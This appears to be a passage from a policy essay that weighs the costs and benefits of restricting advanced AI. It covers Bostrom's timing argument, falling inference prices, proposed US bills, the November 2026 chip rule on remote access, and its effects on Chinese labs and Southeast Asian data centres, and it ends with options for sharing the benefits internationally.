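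### The deaths that a delay allows

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, made the strongest recent case that delay is expensive. He counts only the interests of people who are already alive. About 170,000 people die every day, and he supposes that superintelligence could cure aging and keep everyone's yearly risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old. Average remaining life expectancy would then rise from 40 years to about 1,400. If x is the chance that superintelligence kills everyone, building it at once raises life expectancy as long as

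(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any x below about 97 percent. If superintelligence would add only 20 years to people's lives, the limit falls to 33 percent.

Building it immediately may still be worse than building it a little later, because safety research could lower the risk in the meantime. With 40 years left on average, a person has about a 2.5 percent chance of dying during a year's wait. Suppose research removes a tenth of the remaining danger each year. If the danger is 50 percent, a year's research lowers it to 45 percent and raises everyone's chance of survival from 50 to 55 percent. That is a relative gain of 10 percent, so waiting is clearly better. If the danger is 20 percent, the chance of survival rises from 80 to 82 percent, a relative gain of 2.5 percent, which only just offsets the chance of dying during the wait. If the danger is 5 percent, more lives are lost by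 waiting than saved.

The full calculations in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* match this rough check. If research removes a tenth of the risk each year, the best delay is 9.4 years for a starting risk of 50 percent, about 8 months for 20 percent, and none for 5 percent. Discounting future years by 3 percent lengthens the delay for a 20 percent risk to 2.6 years. Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest once researchers have the finished system to study, so he often favors moving quickly until the system exists, then pausing for months or a few years before using it widely. He warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

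The mathematician Olle Haggstrom, in *full speed ahead*, reads Bostrom's paper as mostly an argument for rushing, a position he calls abhorrent in present circumstances. The paper's conclusion depends on leaving out everyone who might be born later. If their lives count, extinction is vastly worse than a few years' delay, and Bostrom argued in 2003 that even very long delays could then be justified. Bostrom left that side of the question for later work. The conclusion also depends heavily on whether superintelligence would extend lives to 1,400 years, and nobody has evidence that it would.

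These models treat AI as one technology controlled by a single decision-maker. A narrow filter that blocks instructions for making a virus more contagious doesn't noticeably delay a cure for aging, so Bostrom's argument about the harm of delay hardly applies to it. His argument has more force against a halt to all advanced AI. But a country or company that stops alone can't get the safety gains in the models, because others will continue.

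### Restrictions that last only months

Once an open model matches a restricted one, both the loss and the protection from the restriction largely end. If that happens after six months, a restriction that costs $10 billion a year costs $5 billion in total and protects people for half a year, so the required r is still 1 in 1,000 a year. The open model makes the decision less important, but it doesn't change whether the restriction is worthwhile.

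That changes if attackers and legitimate users switch at different times. Suppose attackers adopt the open model after six months, while hospitals take a year. The restriction then provides six months of protection in exchange for a year of lost benefits, and r has to be at least 1 in 500.

How defenders use the time a restriction gives them can matter even more. Suppose the restriction lowers the yearly risk by 1 in 2,000, half the reduction needed to justify its cost. Over six months, it prevents $2.5 billion in expected harm but costs $5 billion, so it isn't worthwhile on its own. If software makers use those months to fix flaws, and the fixes lower the risk by 1 in 10,000 a year for the next five years, they prevent another $5 billion in expected harm. The total benefit is then $7.5 billion, well above the cost.

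How long a restriction lasts depends partly on price. In *The plunging price of thought*, a report for the research group Epoch AI, Roodman (2026) estimates that the lowest cost for AI to reach a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games of skill has fallen since 2023 by about 47 percent a quarter, or 13-fold a year. A summary by Roodman and Bye, *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026), says this is four times as fast as the fall in the cost of DNA sequencing. In January 2025, a score of 75 percent on a difficult science exam cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost four hundredths of a cent.

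At that rate, a task that needs $1 million of computing today would cost about $77,000 in a year and $5,900 in two. A criminal with $10,000 to spend could afford it in about 21 months. A restriction that relies on an ability being expensive therefore won't work for long.

The estimate does not mean that every dangerous ability will be freely available on that schedule. It covers the cost of running models, not of training them, and many of the cheapest models belong to companies that screen requests. Epoch AI's *top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* found that the best open models able to run on a home computer's graphics chip trailed the most advanced models by a year or less. Restricting an ability that exists today may therefore work for about a year, until people can run open models with that ability on their own computers, where no company sees the requests.

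Falling prices can also strengthen the case for some restrictions. The economist Alex Tabarrok (2026) argues in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* that open models are less of a threat than they look, because the leading companies' models are getting cheaper too. If a government delayed the release of a powerful open model, most legitimate users could turn to a cheap commercial one that screens requests, but attackers could not do so as easily. The substitute would therefore reduce L much more than it reduced r.

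A delay by one company postpones dangerous capabilities by much less than the length of the delay. The AI Futures Project estimated in December 2026 that Anthropic's six-week training delay postpones them by two to three days, or 8 to 12 hours for each week of delay.

Invented figures can illustrate how to judge this trade. If dangerous capabilities bring a 1 percent yearly chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe, postponing them by two to three days prevents about $550 million to $820 million in expected harm. If the model is worth $20 billion a year, delaying it costs roughly $2.3 billion, so the postponement alone would not justify the delay. The delay would break even if the staff whom Anthropic moved to safety work also lowered the chance of one such catastrophe by about 1 in 6,000.

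### Halt, restrict access, block misuse or build resilience

In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) take the most restrictive position. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that expects superintelligence built with current methods to cause human extinction by default. They want governments to build an "off switch" (the laws, inspections and chip controls needed to stop advanced AI development everywhere) and then use it, possibly for decades. They list the delay to AI's benefits among the drawbacks of a halt, along with the difficulty of setting it up, but they don't estimate the loss.

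If advocates of a halt to AI development are right about the danger, they don't need to estimate the forgone benefits. At $10 million a life, the lives of 340 million Americans are worth $3,400 trillion, so cutting the yearly chance of extinction by one percentage point would be worth $34 trillion a year, more than the country's output. The dispute over a halt is therefore mostly about whether the danger is real and whether a halt would reduce it. If one large country ignored the halt, the other countries might forgo most of the benefits and remove little of the risk.

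The chip controls and screening that Hendrycks and colleagues propose would forgo much less of the benefit than a halt, but r would fall as open models caught up. Klyman and Piliero's limits on harmful actions would forgo even less of it, but r would depend on catching or deterring attackers in time.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, prefer resilience to non-proliferation. They argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that the knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread and that more developers can afford to build them as costs fall. Restricting AI to a few developers would therefore require extraordinary international cooperation. It would also leave everyone dependent on a few companies, so one flaw could affect many people at once. They would put most defenses where the harm happens. For example, a request for a persuasive email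 doesn't show whether a model's output will be used for marketing or fraud, but an email provider can scan messages for fraud whether a person or a model wrote them.

Resilience costs money but forgoes almost no benefits, and it also protects people from attackers who don't use AI. It weakens the case for restrictions, too. If better defenses lowered the yearly chance of the $10 trillion catastrophe from 1 in 200 to 1 in 2,000, no restriction costing $10 billion a year could pass the test, because removing all the remaining risk would be worth only $5 billion a year. Governments should therefore count resilience as an alternative when they estimate r, as they count substitutes when they estimate L.

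Barnett and Scher doubt that defense can keep up, because biological weapons seem much easier to make than to defend against. This objection is convincing for biology. It is weaker for software, which companies can fix much faster, although hospitals and water plants often install fixes late. The evidence favors restrictions that last for years in biology, and brief ones in computer security that give defenders a head start.

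### Who has to prove what

When the evidence about a model's safety is unclear, the outcome depends on who has the burden of proof. The model stays off the market if the developer must show that it is safe, but goes on sale if the government must show that it is dangerous.

American proposals of late 2026 differ widely on this point. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, compared three of them in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). None is law, and all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models. The fourth proposal in the table is a bill that Anthropic circulated privately in Congress until Politico published it in October. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (The Next Web, October 2026) describes the bill.

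| Proposal | Main rule | What happens to a doubtful model |
|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | An advanced model needs approval before release | It waits |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators work inside AI companies, and developers are liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties | The regulator may block it, and otherwise the developer bears much of the risk |
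| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | A regulator can block dangerous models, but there are no binding federal safety standards | It goes on sale unless the regulator acts |
| Anthropic's leaked bill | The government must show a court an imminent catastrophic risk | It goes on sale |

By the break-even test, Anthropic's standard seems too demanding for the worst dangers. In the example, a restriction is worth a cost of $10 billion a year if it lowers the yearly risk by more than 1 in 1,000. Few judges would call a danger that unlikely imminent. A government held to this standard could lose in court even when the restriction would clearly be worth its cost. The hearing would also take time, and a developer could not take back an open model it had already released.

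Approval before release has the opposite weakness. Testers need about 3,000 trials without a failure to be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000. Nobody can run trials of a catastrophe, so a developer that had to prove safety to that level might never succeed. Even if a model worth $20 billion a year to the public were eventually approved, each month of review would cost about $1.7 billion, unless users had a good alternative. The regulator, like a drug regulator, would also have a motive to hold back too much.

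Liability, as in the SAFE AI Act, leaves the first decision to the developer, who usually knows the most about the model. It works well for damage a company can afford to pay for, but a $10 trillion catastrophe would bankrupt any company long before the victims were paid, so the developer has too little reason to fear one. The draft's evaluators could partly make up for this by giving the government its own evidence before a release. But most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to start, and at the current rate the cost of a given level of performance would fall almost 50-fold in that time.

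A sensible rule would vary the burden of proof with how hard a mistake is to undo. A developer that wants to publish a model's weights might have to show that the model gives little new help with biological weapons. If the model stays on the developer's own computers, where the developer can add a filter or switch it off, the government might have to justify a delay. The government should also have to present fresh evidence every few months to renew any restriction, because both the danger and the substitutes can change that quickly. The order that shut down Fable 5 in June 2026 did not meet such a requirement, since the government did not explain the danger in detail even to Anthropic.

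## Who bears the cost of AI restrictions and how it could be shared

The break-even test adds up the costs of a restriction regardless of who bears them. A $10 billion loss counts the same whether it falls on one company's shareholders or on hospitals in countries that had no say in the decision. Plowshare had so few potential customers that the losers are easy to name. The people who lose from AI restrictions are scattered across many countries and professions, and much of what we can say about their losses is still prediction.

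### Who loses, and how

A company that limits a model to vetted users usually starts with organizations it already knows. When Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, its first partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase. Volunteers who maintain small open-source programs are much harder to vet, as are hospitals in countries where the company has no office. The government order against Fable 5 in June restricted access by nationality, so it applied equally to a Canadian hospital's security staff and a hostile spy. Although these exclusions happened, nobody has yet shown that any particular break-in would have failed if the victim had had access.

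Small firms also lose because getting approved takes about the same amount of work for a firm of any size. Forty hours of paperwork is trivial for a bank with a thousand security workers, but at a company with only one, it takes up that person's whole week. Many small firms and open-source developers avoid the problem by using open-weight models. The best of these come from Chinese laboratories, so American measures against China affect programmers everywhere.

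Patients could lose the most from AI restrictions, but the evidence of harm is weakest for them. If a drug would save 10,000 lives a year, a restriction that delayed it by one week would lead to about 190 deaths. No study has traced such a delay in a patient's treatment to a refused question or a withheld model.

Countries without frontier laboratories depend on decisions made by the US and Chinese governments and a few companies. Hendrycks and colleagues think AI chips may come to determine a nation's economic power, because a country with more chips could run more automated workers. If they are right, countries that can't get chips will fall further behind each year.

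| Group | Documented so far | Predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers and defenders outside vetted lists | No access to some of the strongest models | Break-ins and errors that access would have prevented |
| Small firms and open-source developers | A late flagship model from one Chinese laboratory | Longer gaps between new open models |
| Patients | None | Later treatments |
| Countries without frontier laboratories | New license requirements and more cautious investors | Data centers that nobody builds, and slower growth |

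Some companies may gain from the same restrictions. Anthropic has paused the general release of new frontier models, but after a two-week wait its own researchers can use them to develop the next ones, which is help that a rival without an equally good model doesn't have. Security firms on a vetted list can offer customers a service that other firms can't match. These advantages are also hard to measure, and the companies that have them may lose sales because of the restrictions.

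### The American rule on rented chips

Chip export controls burden whole countries. The United States has barred sales of its most advanced AI chips to China since 2022, but Chinese companies could still rent the chips in data centers elsewhere. In November 2026 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a rule whose stated purpose was to ensure that nobody could get around existing restrictions "through remote computing arrangements involving data centers in third countries" (BIS, 2026). The Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule.

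Earlier controls already required exporters to get a license to supply advanced chips to a Chinese company's foreign branches, as BIS (2026) had reminded them in May. The controls did not cover data centers that belonged to someone else and rented computing power to Chinese customers.

*BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a guide by the law firm Morrison Foerster, explains the new control, which took effect on November 19. A supplier now needs a license if it knows that its chips will go into a data center that provides significant computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or any country under an American arms embargo. Data centers that share work over a network count as one. The requirement also applies if the operator takes on such customers later. Operators that already serve them have until February 17, 2027, to get a license.

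"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance. To find a chip's score, engineers multiply the trillions of operations it performs each second by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so the threshold is

12,000,000 ÷ (1,979 × 8) ≈ 758 chips

The largest AI companies train models on clusters of 100,000 chips or more, so the threshold is far below what they use. *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls* (Garcia Herrero, 2026) estimates that it covers almost any AI data center.

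The rule also requires a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the final customers are. BIS considers the risk of smuggling higher in these countries, according to *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (Tang, 2026). Companies with American headquarters are exempt if their suppliers file reports, which are monthly according to *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). A Malaysian company therefore needs a license to get chips for serving Malaysian hospitals, even if an American competitor in Malaysia is exempt. The exemption may make enforcement easier, but it gives American cloud companies an advantage that has little to do with how dangerous their customers are.

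Stan notes two provisions that limit the cost. The rule exempts recommendation systems for online shops and social media, and it formally repeals a January 2025 regulation that would have required licenses for chips in most of the world, although the government had never enforced that regulation.

### What Chinese laboratories lose

Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, usually releases a major open-weight model every six months. It expects the gap to grow to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). This is a worst-case prediction, since the government may grant some licenses.

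Doubling the gap between new models from six months to a year would put the average user only three months further behind, because the latest model would be six months old on average instead of three. This assumes that each new model would be as good at release as it would have been with the shorter gap.

Moonshot also seems unusually dependent on computing power rented abroad. Garcia Herrero cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that China rents 23 percent of its computing power abroad. If training time depended only on computing power, losing that 23 percent would lengthen six months of training to about eight. On the same assumption, a doubling of training time implies that Moonshot rents about half of its computing power abroad.

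The documented delay is at another laboratory, Z.AI, and began before the chip rule. Z.AI planned to release GLM-5.5 in November and missed the date. One of The Business Times' sources blamed this partly on American companies' defenses against distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a more capable one. The same source said the chip rule could push the release into the first quarter of 2027 or later. Meanwhile, Z.AI released GLM-5.4, a model with 750 billion parameters. The company says its new design lets it match models three or four times as large. If that is true, it supports AI Frontiers' point that better methods can make up for missing chips.

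Chinese chips are a poor substitute so far. Garcia Herrero estimates that two leading ones perform 55 to 75 percent below Nvidia's H100. Their makers still gain from the rule, because Chinese laboratories that can't rent Nvidia's chips need an alternative.

The United States uses chip controls to slow Chinese laboratories, but the controls also hurt small firms in countries such as Kenya or Poland that rely on Moonshot's free models. By slowing open models, the controls also make restrictions on American models last longer, which increases both the protection those restrictions provide and the benefits people forgo.

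### What sellers and host countries lose

The cost to Nvidia looks small. Nvidia reported quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion, up 103 percent in a year. Its forecast for the next quarter, issued the day after BIS released the rule, was about $130 billion and included no data-center computing revenue from China, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). So Nvidia had already given up on direct sales to China. The forecast doesn't show how much revenue Nvidia expects to lose from data centers in other countries that serve Chinese tenants. But when demand is this strong, a seller that can't supply one buyer sells the chip to another and loses only the difference in price.

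Data center owners have more to lose. Garcia Herrero estimates that 32 percent of the working capacity in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia has Chinese owners or tenants, with a share of more than 45 percent in Malaysia and Thailand. The four-country share would be 63 percent if every unknown tenant were Chinese. Banks have lent $48 billion to the region's data centers through shared loans since 2023, including about $15 billion, or 31 percent, from Southeast Asian banks. These figures measure exposure, and the actual loss will depend on how many tenants leave and who replaces them.

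Malaysia is the most exposed country. CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026) reports that the country has attracted nearly $100 billion in data center investment since 2021. *Sudden chill amid a boom* (Mustaffa, 2026) reports that data centers and cloud computing made up 35.2 percent of all government-approved investment in the first nine months of 2026. A property consultant in Johor, the main data center region, told Mustaffa that investors had become more selective but had not fled. A former manager of a Malaysian project said up to half of the capacity already under contract in Southeast Asia "may not happen."

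That prediction probably overstates the loss. The same manager explained that, to lock in the price, operators sign up for more electricity than they may need, so they might never have built some of this capacity. A large part of the money would also have gone to foreign chipmakers. Malaysia's own loss is the wages, taxes, rent and electricity sales it would have earned, minus what it can earn from new tenants. Operators are already approaching potential American tenants.

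The price of renting an Nvidia B300 chip fell from $7.72 an hour at the end of October to $7.19 in late November, according to The Business Times. The cause is unclear. If the rule contributed, owners lost 7 percent of their income per chip, but customers who could still rent one saved the same amount. Counting only the owners' loss would overstate the cost to the world, because that money was transferred to customers.

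### Four ways to share the cost

The nuclear explosion service promised in Article V of the NPT had no proven product, no budget, no deadline and no supplier with a firm duty to provide it. Checking whether current proposals for AI have these four things shows how much they would deliver.

| Remedy | Is there a benefit to deliver? | Budget | Supplier with a duty | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vetting with published criteria and appeal | Yes, from existing models | Small, from the company | None without a law or contract | Easy to set, in days |
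| Subsidized access | Yes, for defenders and scientists | Up to $100 million in credits from Anthropic | Only the company's own pledge | Until the credits run out |
| Supervised access to withheld models | Yes for finding software flaws, less certain in biology | None set aside | None | None |
| International benefit sharing | Yes | A UN target of $3 billion | None | None |

AI passes the first test, which peaceful nuclear explosions failed. The other three depend on political will, and so far AI does almost as poorly on them as the explosions did in 1968.

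### Vetting with an appeal

A company could publish who qualifies to use a restricted AI capability, what evidence applicants need and how soon they will get an answer. It would give reasons for each refusal and allow appeals to a reviewer who could overrule it. The reviewer should be independent because the company, like a drug regulator, has a motive to refuse too many applicants. Companies could also publish refusal rates by country and size of organization, which would show whether small foreign applicants are refused more often.

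Allowing appeals can weaken security. Suppose 10,000 people apply for access and 10 of them are attackers. Reviewers refuse nine of the attackers but also 5 percent of the honest applicants, or about 500 people. On appeal, they approve 400 of those 500 and, by mistake, one of the nine attackers. The appeals reduce the number of honest people refused by 80 percent but double the number of attackers with access, from one to two.

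Whether that is a good trade depends on how much harm one attacker could do. It probably is for a tool that finds ordinary software flaws, since the 400 extra defenders will fix many of those flaws. For help with designing a pathogen, the harm from one more attacker could outweigh everything the 400 would achieve, so a successful appeal should perhaps lead only to supervised use.

Published criteria can also help attackers prepare a convincing application. Companies can reduce this problem by asking applicants for evidence that is hard to fake, such as proof that they control the systems they want to test, and by giving little weight to how cleverly they describe the project.

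### Paying for access

Approval does little for a defender who can't afford the model. Anthropic promised its Mythos Preview partners and other defenders up to $100 million in usage credits, along with $4 million for open-source security groups. That provides a budget and a named supplier, which is more than Article V ever had. But Anthropic chose the recipients and can decline to renew the offer. The credits also cost Anthropic less than their face value and may win it future customers.

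There is also a good case for public funding. When a defender fixes a flaw in free software, people who paid nothing are safer too, so private buyers will pay for too little of this work. Morgenstern and Heiss made the same argument for public funding of the first Plowshare tests. The United States already runs a pilot program, the National AI Research Resource, which gives academics computing time and access to models. It serves researchers based in the United States, so it doesn't help the countries that lose most from restrictions.

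The timing of the subsidy matters more than its size, because AI prices fall quickly. Defenders need help during the months when an AI ability is new and expensive. Credits also don't provide the people that small hospitals and water plants need to install the fixes.

### Supervised use of withheld models

Some models may be too dangerous to give even to vetted users. Outsiders could still benefit if the company that developed the model ran it for them. A hospital could submit its software, the company's staff would have the model search it for flaws, and only the hospital would receive the results and repairs. A scientist could work in a monitored room, as researchers do with confidential American census records, and a reviewer would check any results before release.

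This resembles the 1967 American offer to blast harbors for other countries. The approach has a better chance of working for AI, because the customer gets something useful and can learn little from a repaired program about how to build the model.

Supervision is harder when the result itself may be dangerous. A reviewer can test whether a software fix works, but may be unable to tell whether a new protein could cause harm. Applicants would also have to show their secrets to an AI company that might compete with them. A university or a government laboratory could run the service instead, though it would have to guard the model against theft as securely as its owner does. No company or government has accepted a duty to offer this kind of access broadly.

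### Sharing between countries

*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025) distinguishes three things that richer countries could share: resources for building AI, such as chips and training; access to finished models; and the money AI earns. Each would help a different group. Chips help a country with engineers and reliable electricity, while a clinic without either gains more from a finished service in its own language.

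The best-known plan for sharing money is the "windfall clause," which researchers at Oxford and elsewhere proposed in 2020. AI companies would promise to give away part of any profit above a very high threshold, such as 1 percent of world output, which is now about $1.2 trillion a year. At the rate of its latest quarter, Nvidia's revenue is about $463 billion a year before any costs, so even the largest seller of AI chips would owe nothing. The plan might matter a great deal if one company came to dominate the world economy, but it would not help people who lose access this year.

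Governments have agreed on much less. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and a yearly meeting on how to govern it, but neither provides computing power or models. In February 2026 Secretary-General António Guterres called for a $3 billion fund to help developing countries build AI skills and infrastructure. The fund would depend on voluntary contributions.

Britain's proposed Manchester Compact is at an earlier stage. Prime Minister Andy Burnham announced on November 30, 2026 that Britain would seek the agreement during its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies. The compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use (UK Prime Minister's Office, 2026, *We need to draw a line in the sand*). "Beneficial use" could mean anything from a statement of good intentions to a promise of computing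 time. The weaker versions would not oblige anyone to provide anything, which was India's complaint about the 1968 draft of Article V.

The IAEA's help with nuclear medicine and pest control is a better precedent than Article V, because an agency runs it with a yearly budget. An equivalent promise for AI might require any company that withholds a model to set aside 1 percent of its computing capacity for approved projects in other countries, starting within 30 days and ending when the model goes on general sale. Companies would probably resist this promise because it would be easy to check.

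### When sharing spreads the danger

Sharing a dangerous technology can defeat the purpose of restricting it, as Canada found after supplying India's CIRUS reactor. With AI, the risk depends on what a country or company shares. Sharing money or finished results spreads little of the underlying ability. Giving customers online access to a model spreads more, because they can use distillation to copy some of its abilities. Chips can end up with someone other than the approved buyer. American officials suspect that Megaspeed, a Singapore company, diverted Nvidia chips to China, and on November 24 they blacklisted it and six related firms. Model weights are the riskiest thing to share, because nobody can take them back.

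Hendrycks and colleagues stress the danger from terrorists. That danger is a strong reason not to share model weights or sell chips without tracking them, but a much weaker reason to refuse to give a foreign hospital a list of the flaws in its own software.

Refusing to share a dangerous technology can also spread the danger. Brazil and India both treated the nuclear powers' monopoly on peaceful explosions as a reason to keep the right to build their own. A government that can't rely on access to American models may pay for an independent laboratory or adopt open models that no company monitors. Nobody has measured whether this effect is larger than the risk from sharing, and the answer probably differs between providing a supervised service and shipping chips.

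The United States has tried attaching conditions to chip sales. Under a January 2026 rule, officials review sales to China of certain older chips, such as Nvidia's H200, case by case instead of presuming that they will refuse. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* lists the conditions, including independent testing in the United States and checks on customers and remote users, which address the danger of misuse. Exporters must also certify that there is enough supply for the American market, a condition that puts American buyers first rather than addressing misuse.
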